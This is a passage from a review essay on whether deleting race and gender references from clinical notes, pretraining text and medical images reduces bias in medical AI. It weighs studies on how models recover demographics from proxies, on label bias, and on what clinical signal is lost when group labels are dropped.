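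Schaefer and Roberts did not test MOBERT on any clinical task. Because the edit left almost everything about patients in place, it should remove very little medical knowledge and do very little to reduce prejudice towards patients.

### Hiding groups from the model's internal vectors

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, left the words in the notes but tried to keep the patient's gender out of the model's internal vectors. They started from SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III.

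Before trying to reduce any bias, Zhang and colleagues measured how training on clinical notes had changed SciBERT. They took sentences on eight topics, such as diabetes, addiction and HIV, and compared the model's probabilities for male and female words. These differed significantly on two topics before the training and on seven afterwards. The trained model mostly favoured male words, in line with the male majority in the notes, even for high blood pressure, which is about equally common in men and women. Because the study tested the model before and after this training, it gives better evidence of where such associations come from than Soetan's audit does. It suggests that editing clinical notes would prevent at least some of them.

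Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the notes and, at the same time, against a second network trained to predict gender from the model's vectors. They then used the vectors for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital or had pneumonia, and counted the tasks with a statistically significant gap between men and women.

| Type of gap | Tasks with a gap, original model | Tasks with a gap, debiased model |
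|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients the model catches (recall) | 13 | 9 |
| Share of healthy patients it clears (specificity) | 20 | 20 |
| Share of all patients it labels as sick (parity) | 25 | 25 |

Even the drop from 13 to 9 significant gaps is weak evidence of improvement. With 57 tasks and a 95% confidence level, about three gaps would look significant by chance, and a gap can fall below the threshold without shrinking much. A classifier trained afterwards could still extract the patient's gender from the supposedly neutral vectors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second network was too weak to constrain a model as large as BERT.

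They also question the goal of removing every trace of gender from the vectors. Without any trace of gender, the model would have to predict each disease at the same rate in men and women, which is wrong for any disease that is more common in one than the other.

Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024) conclude in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models* that debiasing does not compromise performance on later tasks. They tried three ways of changing the models, none of which removed any text. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during extra training. The other two subtract biased directions from the model's vectors. The study is sometimes used as evidence that removing text is harmless, but it did not test removal.

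Xie and colleagues tested four biomedical models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, after each of the three treatments. Accuracy fell slightly in 11 of the 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The largest fall was from 78.6% to 75.1%, or about 17 of the 500 test questions. Any one of these falls could be chance, but their consistent direction suggests a real loss. They think the treatments removed relevant medical information along with the bias. Scores on general language tests barely fell.

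Xie and colleagues' definition of bias makes such a loss likely. Their list of diseases stereotypically associated with Black Americans includes sickle cell anaemia, an inherited disease that is much more common in people of African descent. Removing this link would improve a model's bias score but also remove accurate medical knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that some of the biases are medically necessary, and leave it to medical professionals to decide which ones.

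### Editing the pretraining text

All these experiments began with a model that had already learned about men, women and race from general text. To test the effect of changing that text, researchers have to repeat part of pretraining, which they can do only with models whose training data and intermediate versions are public.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) reran the last 7% of training for four models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also reran the last 21%. They tested the models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. All the retrained models relied less on stereotypes, and the largest began to favour the opposite of the stereotype. Its general ability to predict text was only slightly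 worse.

The experiment shows that a model's associations can change late in training and that a one-way swap can easily overshoot. This result was useful to Biderman and colleagues because they wanted to study how bias forms, but a medical developer who overshot would have replaced one false association with another.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated the pronoun experiment on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a newer family of open models. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation the model had stereotyped, and this again reduced the bias.

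Another of their experiments is closer to deletion. They picked facts, such as the capital of France, that the model had learned during a short stretch of training, and reran that stretch with some of the documents replaced. When they replaced every document that contained both terms in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the model got fewer of these facts right, but it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than a program that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term. Those documents made up between 17% and 44% of the text, while the documents that contained both terms made up less than 5%.

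Medical associations may behave in the same way. If so, deleting the passages where "Black" and "sarcoidosis" occur together would weaken the association but not remove it, since the model could infer it from other passages or retain it from earlier training. Deleting every reference to Black people would probably remove the association, but it would also prevent the model from learning anything else about them. If a doctor then described a patient as "Black" in a prompt, the model would have had almost no training on that use of the word.

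Researchers can test edits to a whole corpus with less computing by using very small models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears and reads by age 13. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for an ordinary BERT. They tried several edits to the training text and measured the models' stereotypes, grammar and simple world knowledge.

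Adding a gender-swapped copy of each gendered sentence clearly reduced stereotyping. The model learned more slowly at first but nearly caught up with longer training. Because the copies made the corpus 59% larger, Trhlik and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences added instead. That model learned just as slowly, and its stereotyping fell only a little, so the swapping must have caused most of the improvement. Randomly changing race and gender references throughout the corpus reduced stereotyping more and slightly raised the performance scores.

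Trhlik and colleagues then removed toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.4% of the corpus. This reduced stereotyping considerably and lowered performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by the same amount but reduced stereotyping much less. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, stereotyping fell surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) raises the same objection to synthetic training text in general, since the models that write it have biases from their own training data.

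Of these results, the toxicity result is the most encouraging for medicine, because removing hateful sentences leaves nearly all references to patients in place. But these tests mostly cover everyday stereotypes. A neutrally worded textbook paragraph containing a race-based kidney formula would pass any toxicity filter.

No published experiment seems to have deleted demographic references from the pretraining text of a model as large as those now in use. The reason is mostly the cost of training. Trhlik and colleagues note that Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, while BERT's corpus had about 3 billion. The closest experiments, on Pythia and OLMo 2, swapped pronouns in the training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters for part of their training, and neither included a medical test. It is therefore unknown how much medical knowledge a large model would lose if its developer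 deleted these references from the start.

### What filters and redaction tools get wrong

A program that edits billions of documents makes mistakes that nobody sees. Some come from words with two meanings, like the "white" in "white blood cells". Another example is "cervical", which doctors use for the neck as well as for the cervix. Minot and colleagues compared their ranking of gendered words in MIMIC-III with one based on BERT's vectors, and "cervical" came 18,374th in theirs but seventh in the BERT ranking. A deletion list based on the BERT ranking would remove the location of the fracture from notes on broken necks.

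Filters that drop whole documents can do more damage. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. C4's makers had dropped every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 dropped pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

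The filter also removed some dialects far more often than others. It dropped 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. These figures are approximate because Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a statistical model built from tweets, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 dropped pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

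The word list used to filter C4 included "sex", so a single phrase such as "matched for age and sex" was enough to exclude a medical article. The filter was meant to remove obscenity, but one that dropped every page with a demographic word would exclude medical articles on a larger scale. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists at all.

Names can also reveal demographic information. If a program removes "Asian" from a note but leaves the surname Nguyen, the note may still suggest the patient's ethnicity. Hospitals already use software to remove names for privacy, and *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine such tools, including products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its 16,000 test notes combined names from 16 demographic sets with 100 templates based on real discharge records, and contained more than 116,000 mentions of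 names.

The nine tools varied widely in quality. One popular free program, spaCy, found only 63% of the names, while another, flair, found 97%. Most also had statistically significant gaps between racial groups in how many names they found. On average, the tools recognised rare white names better than fairly common Asian ones. They also tended to miss names that are ordinary English words, and most did worse when a name suggested one gender and the rest of the note suggested another.

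Training text prepared with these tools would still contain more names from some groups than from others, because the tools would remove white patients' names more reliably than Asian patients' names. This problem is easier to fix than most. When Xiao and colleagues trained two of the free tools further on clinical notes with a wider range of names, both found more names overall and the gaps between groups shrank.

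## Can a model work out the demographics anyway?

Even a perfect redaction tool removes only what is on its list. The rest of a note still describes the patient's illnesses, family and behaviour, which differ between demographic groups. In Minot and colleagues' experiment, BERT relearned patients' sex from such clues. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of religion and sexual orientation affect models' medical answers, adds family history and narrative style as clues.

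Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether models could recover race in the same way. They used 669,000 nursing notes on 28,000 patients in MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and 3.6 million on 30,000 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. All the patients had described themselves as Black or white.

To decide what to delete, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict race from the full notes and reviewed its most predictive words by hand. They deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" wherever they appeared. From the New York notes, they also deleted predictive area codes, hospital names and neighbourhoods such as Harlem. They then trained new models to predict race from the remaining text.

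The best model at telling Black patients from white patients counted words and ignored their order. Its AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white patient, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC stayed above 0.7 in every hospital unit and disease group tested. An earlier attempt on MIMIC data reached only 0.62, but it put all non-white patients into one category.

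### The words that give race away

| Kind of clue | Typical of notes on Black patients | Typical of notes on white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle (cell), asthma, hypertension | hypothyroidism |
| Condition of the skin | "mongolian" (a bluish birthmark in babies) | reddened, bruising, pale, rash |
| Attitude to the patient | difficult, demanding | |
| Family and religion | (family) members, Baptist, Bible | husband, spouse, kosher, Hebrew |

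Some of these clues are ordinary clinical information. Sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure are more common in Black patients, so nurses mention them more often in those patients' notes.

The skin words are more worrying. Nurses should record bruising, redness and rashes in every patient, and Adam and colleagues know of no clinical reason why white patients should have more of them. They suspect that nurses sometimes miss these signs on darker skin, which dermatology textbooks seldom show, though word counts can't prove it. Intensive care patients often cannot move, so an overlooked patch of damaged skin can become a serious injury. If they are right, the notes omit some of Black patients' symptoms, and deleting words from the notes cannot restore that missing information.

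Other words seem to reflect attitudes. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. In Boston, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of white patients, but part of that gap comes from the phrase "difficult stick", which means the patient's veins are hard to find. One of the models, a version of SciBERT, also linked praise with white patients. When the researchers added a sentence containing "loving and caring" to a note on a Black patient, the model changed its prediction to white.

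Notes still differ even between patients in similar circumstances. Among married women in Boston, 64% of white patients had a note that mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of Black patients.

Adam and colleagues then removed the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes, and the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.73. The model could still detect race, even though the deleted words included several symptoms and diagnoses.

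Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess the race of ten Boston patients, five Black and five white, from redacted notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that a doctor supervising a model would probably not notice if it relied on race.

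That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between doctors and models is less fair than it looks. The researchers picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten notes. The best model also had all of a patient's notes, while the doctors saw only one.

### How much bias gets through

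A model that can infer race may not use it. To see what happens when the training data contain biased decisions, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults from the Boston database. They assigned an invented condition, such as acute pain, to half of the patients in each group, then invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. In one version, 80% of eligible white patients received the treatment, compared with 70% of eligible Black patients.

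They trained a model to predict these decisions from the real, redacted notes and the invented condition. The model's recommendations reproduced about three tenths of the disparity in the training data. A disparity of 10 percentage points became a gap of 3 points, and one of 30 points became a gap of nearly 10.

A short calculation explains why some of the bias gets through and some does not. Let G be 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a white patient, and let t be the text of the redacted note. Write m(t, 1) and m(t, 0) for the predictions that an aware model would make for a Black and a white patient with that text. Write p(t) for P(G = 1 | t), the probability that a patient with that text is Black. A blind model that has learned the data perfectly predicts

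m(t) = p(t) × m(t, 1) + (1 − p(t)) × m(t, 0)

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses the general form of this equation to explain how insurers can discriminate by proxy. The model doesn't have to estimate p(t) separately or have any concept of race, because any predictor that fits the data well enough will give these averages.

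Now suppose that the text affects the prediction only through what it reveals about race. Then m(t, 0) is a constant, c, and m(t, 1) is c + d, where d is the difference between the groups. The equation reduces to

m(t) = c + d × p(t)

Averaging this over the Black patients and over the white patients, and subtracting, gives the gap between the groups:

gap = d × L, where L = E[p(t) | G = 1] − E[p(t) | G = 0]

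L is the average inferred probability of being Black among Black patients, minus the same average among white patients. If the text contains no clues about race, p(t) is the same for every patient and L is 0. If the text always reveals the patient's race, L is 1 and the blind model reproduces the whole difference.

The simulation implies an L of about 0.3. Because the two groups were the same size, the average inferred probability of being Black would then be 0.65 for Black patients and 0.35 for white patients. With treatment rates of 70% for Black patients and 80% for white patients, the blind model would predict 80 − 10 × 0.65 = 73.5% for the average Black patient and 80 − 10 × 0.35 = 76.5% for the average white patient, a gap of 3 points.

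The measured AUC roughly agrees with this figure. If the scores for two equally large groups form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to an L of about 0.33, and an AUC of 0.73 to about 0.16. By that estimate, deleting the 50 most predictive words would halve the bias that gets through, a larger improvement than the modest fall in AUC suggests. The match may be partly luck, since the simulated model was trained on only about 3,200 patients, whose notes contained 54,000 different words.

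The calculation applies to any difference between the groups, including a medically real one. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, the groups are equally large, and L is again 0.3. The blind model will predict an average risk of 16.5% for the first group and 13.5% for the second. It underestimates the risk for the group that needs more attention, through the same mechanism that reduced the unjust gap in pain treatment. Deleting more clues lowers L for both kinds of difference, because the same equation applies to both.

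Some of these assumptions don't hold for real notes, which contain symptoms and test results as well as clues to race, so c varies with the text. The gap is then dL plus the difference between the two groups' average values of c(t). The second term may be legitimate, for example if one group has more diabetes, or it may come from biased notes. The difference d can also vary from patient to patient, and a model trained on too little data will not learn the true averages.

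The equation also describes predicted probabilities, but hospitals often need a yes or a no. A cut-off can turn a small gap in predictions into a much larger gap in recommendations. Suppose the hospital in the example above recommends treatment only when the prediction exceeds 75%. Only patients whose notes make them look more likely to be white than Black would qualify. If the scores follow bell curves and the AUC is 0.83, that means about three quarters of the white patients and one quarter of the Black patients. With a cut-off of 70%, nearly everyone would qualify.

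Inferring race does no harm of this kind if d is zero. Lindholm and colleagues give an example where one of the insurer's data fields has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute. The blind price and the aware price are still identical, because the attribute adds no information about expected claims once the insurer knows everything else. An AUC for detecting race therefore measures an opportunity for bias, and someone still has to test whether using race would help the model perform its task.

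Lindholm's group has also proposed a way to stop the inference, described in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). It replaces p(t) in the first equation with a fixed number, such as the demographic group's share of all customers. Everyone then gets the same mixture of the two group values, however many clues their data contain. In the simple case above, the gap disappears, whether it was unjust or medically real. But the developer has to know people's group membership to calculate the two values, and removal deletes that information.

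### Race in X-rays

Medical images contain no demographic words to delete, but image models can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists normally cannot do. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays to distinguish Black, white and Asian patients. The AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99, and almost as high when they tested a model on a collection it had not seen. Models also recognised race from chest scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, with somewhat lower scores.

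Banerjee and colleagues tried to find out what models use to recognise race in medical images, but could not. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 at most, and a list of the patient's diagnoses did little better. When they dimmed the brightest parts of the images to hide differences in bone density, the models' AUC was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another. Models often did nearly as well with a single square covering a ninth of the image as with the whole image. They also recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

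A model trained only to detect disease can still learn information about patients' race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced only its last layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, even though the rest of the network had not been trained to predict race.

This test does not show that the network used the information when it diagnosed disease, because a new last layer can pick up signals that the original one ignored. Banerjee and colleagues worry that doctors could not tell when a model was misusing race, though they do not consider recognising race a problem in itself. They also doubt that developers can make image models colour-blind, because hiding race would require degrading the images so badly that diagnosis would suffer too.

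### When race becomes harder to detect

Later work was more successful at hiding demographics. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, trained models on chest X-rays that they had randomly rotated, slanted, shrunk and bent with a fisheye effect. They suspected that models use race, age or sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and hoped the distortions would make this harder. The method does not require race labels.

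Training on distorted images reduced the AUC for recognising Black patients from 0.954 to 0.826, and for Asian patients from 0.937 to 0.712. The average AUC for finding disease fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724. Differences in error rate also shrank, by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes.

For race, the difference in error rate fell only very slightly, from 0.055 to 0.052, and the 95% intervals (0.010 to 0.100 and 0.007 to 0.097) overlap almost entirely. The distortions should have cut L for Black patients roughly in half, by the same bell-curve estimate as before. L describes predictions, not error rates, so the two reductions need not match, but the difference in error rate would probably have fallen far more if inferred race were the main cause of the disparity.

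The results for sex raise the same doubt. The distortions barely affected the recognition of sex (AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.986), yet the gap between men and women shrank by the largest percentage. Distorted images may simply make a model more robust by making it rely on the lungs instead of incidental features of the image. Wang and colleagues' heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer, fit that explanation as well as their own.

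A model that classified cancer pathology reports seemed to depend very little on race. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues, 2026) used 3.5 million reports from six American cancer registries. A neural network turned each report into a list of 400 numbers. The researchers trained one classifier to predict from these numbers where the cancer had started, and another to predict the patient's race.

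Shivanna and colleagues then compared the 50 numbers that mattered most to each classifier and found 12 on both lists. Removing those 12 and retraining the cancer classifier lowered its accuracy by 0.07%. Its performance for white, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. They conclude that the network can classify cancers without significant demographic bias.

The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The 12 shared numbers accounted for 40% of the importance in the cancer classifier but only 6.5% in the race classifier, so removing them left nearly all the information about race in place. After the removal, four numbers still ranked among the top 50 for both tasks, and they accounted for as much of the race classifier's importance as the original 12 had. The classifiers' recall, the share of true cases they find, also differed between racial groups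 by an average of about 0.52 before the removal. That gap hardly changed afterwards, although the figure is unreliable because some groups had tiny samples.

The race classifier was right 84% of the time, but 84% of the reports came from white patients, so always answering "white" would have been as accurate. Pathology reports describe tissue, so they may contain fewer clues to race than nursing notes, which describe the patient and family. Race should also add little to the prediction when a report already describes the tumour in detail. Both L and d in the equation may therefore be small for this task.

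Shivanna and colleagues also found that the race information they did detect was spread thinly over many of the 400 numbers. Ahsan and colleagues found something similar in OLMo, though other researchers have isolated internal features of language models that respond to race. Where the information is spread out, a developer cannot remove it by deleting a few numbers. Adam and colleagues had the same problem when they tried deleting a few words.

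### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A model can also pick up bias without inferring race. The race-blind program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used each patient's past medical costs as one of its inputs, and those costs reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

Adding race to the inputs would have changed little, because the program's cost predictions were already roughly accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The problem was the use of cost as the label, so deleting demographic references could not have fixed it.

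To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, none of which used race as an input. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model, so changing the label nearly doubled their share.

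Doctors could look at a patient's records before deciding on enrolment, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%.

Removing demographic references can reduce the errors caused by a bad label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a condition under which leaving out a feature improves a model's predictions. Let Y be the true outcome, such as medical need, and Y′ the recorded substitute, such as cost. If, among people who match on all the model's other inputs, a feature Z rises with Y′ but falls with Y, or the reverse, then leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y. The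 result also holds if Z is unrelated to Y among those people, and it assumes that the full model's prediction is linear in Z.

Race could meet this condition in the cost example. Black patients have lower costs than other equally ill patients. If their need is equal or greater, a model that receives race will predict costs better and need worse. This is a good argument for a blind model when developers have to use a biased label. But they can rarely check the condition, because they usually use cost only when they have no record of need.

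Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, which includes later health. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all the inputs and the other using only current health. The smaller model identified more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients, however many places the program had. But the experiment removed demographics and past costs together, and removing past costs may account for most of the improvement.

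Choosing a better label addresses the cause more directly, and a hospital may not need much data to do it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that compares how possible labels behave for each group, and reports that the tool could pick the least biased of Obermeyer's three outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients. The tool analyses Black and white patients separately, so a hospital that had deleted race from its records could not use it.

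## What clinical signal is lost?

The clinical signal lost by deleting a demographic label depends on why the group is associated with the disease. The association may come from anatomy or physiology, inherited variants, living conditions, or how doctors and devices measure patients. A more direct variable could often replace the label, but hospitals don't always record it.

| Reason for the association | Example | What could replace the group label |
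|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and physiology | Liver tests read differently in men and women | Pregnancy status, organs present, hormone levels |
| Inherited variants | A drug reaction tied to a variant found mostly in Asia | A genetic test |
| Living conditions | Diseases linked to poverty, smoking or pollution | Measures of those exposures |
| Measurement | Oxygen readings that are less accurate on dark skin | Measured skin tone, or a better device |

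### Bodies and genes

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, studied a popular dataset of 583 Indian patient records, 416 of them from people with liver disease. The enzymes ALT and AST ranked fourth and fifth among the predictors of disease in women, but seventh and eighth in men. Albumin, a protein made by the liver, ranked higher in men. Straw and Wu rebuilt four types of published model from these data, and every type missed a larger share of the ill women than of the ill men, by 2.6 to 24 percentage points.

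These models already had the patient's sex as an input. A simple model with a single term for sex can raise or lower every woman's predicted risk, but it can't give an enzyme more weight in women than in men. Disease was also more common in the data among men (73%) than women (65%), which pushes a model towards diagnosing disease in men.

Straw and Wu tried to fix the shortage of women by adding artificial records, but the gap persisted in three of the four model types. In the enlarged data, only 31% of the women were ill, compared with 54% of the men, so the correction added another reason the models might miss illness in women. The rankings are better evidence of a physical difference than the error rates, although they come from only 142 women.

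Age and pregnancy change test results too. Alkaline phosphatase, another liver marker, rises in late pregnancy because the placenta produces it, and in adolescence because growing bone does. A model that doesn't know the patient is pregnant, or is 15, may mistake a normal result for a sign of disease. A record of the pregnancy would be more useful than the word "female". Age is harder to replace because it reflects many bodily changes at once and doctors already know it exactly.

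For risks caused by inherited variants, a patient's genotype is usually a better variable than ancestry. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people who carry the gene variant HLA-B\*15:02, which is common in parts of China and South-East Asia and rare in people of European descent. About one in 40 people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent carries one of three inherited BRCA variants that greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In the general population, roughly one person in 400 carries any harmful BRCA variant.

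A genetic test shows whether a patient carries the risk variant, whatever the notes say about descent, but clinicians often order the test because of the patient's descent. A model trained on text that never mentions "Han Chinese" alongside "carbamazepine" would be less likely to suggest testing. If a hospital tested everyone before prescribing the drug, it could remove the label without missing patients who need the test.

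*KRAS and BRAF Mutation Rates and Survival Outcomes in Colorectal Cancer* reports that mutation rates in bowel tumours differed between ethnic groups. In a model of 203 patients that included BRAF status, cancer stage and treatment, race did not predict survival. This is only weak evidence that tumour tests can replace race, because overall survival did not differ significantly between the six ethnic groups in the first place.

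### Living conditions and unreliable records

When a group is sicker because it is poorer or breathes dirtier air, race is a proxy for those conditions. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend that clinical software consider such social and environmental factors. For some conditions, ordinary clinical facts may make race unnecessary. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* modelled the risk of bowel cancer and advanced precancerous growths from facts such as age, weight, smoking and diabetes. After adjustment for these factors, African American patients had 1.08 times the odds of European American patients, but the 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 1.54, so there could still be a sizeable difference in either direction.

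Some differences arise because a measurement is less accurate in one group. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites research showing that its accuracy differs by race, and that the low oxygen it misses carries a higher risk of death. A model that gets the reading without the patient's race can't correct for this error. Race is a crude substitute for skin tone here. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, point out that doctors can measure skin tone objectively, for example with colour charts.

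Family history is a less obvious case. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest white. Black participants were slightly more likely than white participants to develop bowel cancer over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%).

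A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but made no difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98). A blind model has to use one odds ratio for everyone, which in this case was 1.26. The aware model, which could use a separate odds ratio for each race, used 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants.

The aware model predicted risk more accurately for both groups, whereas the blind model underestimated it for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613. But among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a screening programme that used the aware model would have invited more Black people.

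Zink and colleagues argue that poorer recording of family history in Black participants is an important cause of the low risk ratio they found, 0.98. But missing records alone explain very little of it. Suppose 10% of Black participants had an affected relative, this multiplied their risk by 1.74, and the survey recorded one for only 5.9%. The group with no recorded history would then include a few people at higher risk, which would raise the group's average risk by about 3%. The measured ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.69. Wrong reports, such as an uncle's stomach cancer remembered as bowel cancer, would lower the ratio much more.

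Family history also cannot account for most of the change in who gets screened, since more than nine in ten participants reported none. Among those people, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues found that their results held when they added education, income and insurance, so the usual social measures did not replace race. Their advice to include race in the model holds up even if their explanation is incomplete. In clinical text, "no family history of bowel cancer" may therefore be less reassuring in a Black patient's note than in another patient's, and a model can learn this only if it has information about race.

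### The same arithmetic, opposite answers

All these examples depend on the recorded difference between groups being real. If it isn't, the label does harm, and the numbers in the records may look much the same either way.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and doctors treat anyone whose risk of a disease is at least 5%. The blind model in this example has no proxies for the group, so it predicts the average risk for everyone.

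| | B's risk is really higher | Doctors under-diagnose B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in A and in B | 2% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| Risk in the records, A and B | 2% and 10% | 10% and 2% |
| Blind model predicts | 3.6% for everyone | 8.4% for everyone |
| Blind model treats | Nobody | Everyone |
| Aware model treats | Only B | Only A |
| Who misses B's 20 cases | The blind model | The aware model |

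The loss is the same size in both columns. A 5% threshold implies that treating 20 people is just worthwhile if one of them is ill, so the burden of each treatment is a twentieth of the benefit to a sick patient. Treating everyone in group B helps 20 people and imposes a burden equal to the benefit of helping 10, so the net gain is equivalent to helping 10 people. The blind model misses that gain when B's risk is really higher, and the aware model misses it when doctors under-diagnose B.

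The blind model gives the right answer about the under-diagnosed group only because that group is small. It dilutes the bad records with good ones without detecting which are bad. If B made up 700 of the 1,000 patients, the model would predict 4.4% for everyone, so nobody would be treated and all 100 cases would be missed. Group size matters just as much when the difference between the groups is real. In that case, with 400 patients in B, the blind average would be 5.2%, and everyone would get treatment.

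If the notes contained clues to the patient's group, and L (the previous section's measure of how much such clues reveal) were again 0.3, the average prediction for group B would be about 5.5% in the first column and 6.5% in the second. The clues would help some of B's patients get treatment in one case and cause some of them to miss it in the other.

The under-diagnosis column meets the condition that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved for leaving a feature out, but a developer can't tell from the records alone which column describes the hospital. Finding out requires an independent check on the outcome, such as testing a sample of patients regardless of whether a doctor suspected the disease.

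*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes such a check for diabetes. A model was trained to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, weight for height, and race or ethnicity. Compared with a standard that also counted blood tests, it underestimated risk in every group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race or ethnicity did not correct for the missing diagnoses, but this doesn't show that a model without that information would have done better. Diabetes really is more common in some of the under-diagnosed groups, so both columns of the table can apply to the same patients.

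A model is most at risk of reproducing flaws in medical records when the outcome it predicts is itself a doctor's decision, such as hospital admission. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that using race as an input to an emergency department model may make it underestimate the chance of admission for certain groups. The paper suggests using race to audit such models instead.

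### Why more information should help

Manski and colleagues, who are economists, prove that using race can never make patients worse off on average if certain assumptions hold. In a simple version of their proof, treating a sick patient is worth 1 and treating anyone costs c. A doctor who knows only that the risk is p should treat if p is above c, so the best decision is worth

V(p) = max(0, p − c)

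Plotted against p, this is a flat line that turns upward at c. For any curve that bends only upward, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the risks in different groups of otherwise identical patients, then

average of V(pᵢ) ≥ V(average of pᵢ)

The left side is what a doctor achieves by deciding group by group, and the right side is what the doctor achieves using only the overall risk. The two are equal when every group should get the same treatment. Otherwise, the left side is larger by the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by their average benefit from the change. When B's risk is really higher, the difference is 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.01 per patient, or the 10 units per 1,000 found above.

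The proof applies to any characteristic that changes the estimated risk, whether race, postcode or shoe size, even if it doesn't cause the disease. Manski and colleagues accept that better measures, such as genotype or social deprivation, could make race unnecessary, but argue that until doctors have them, dropping race discards useful information.

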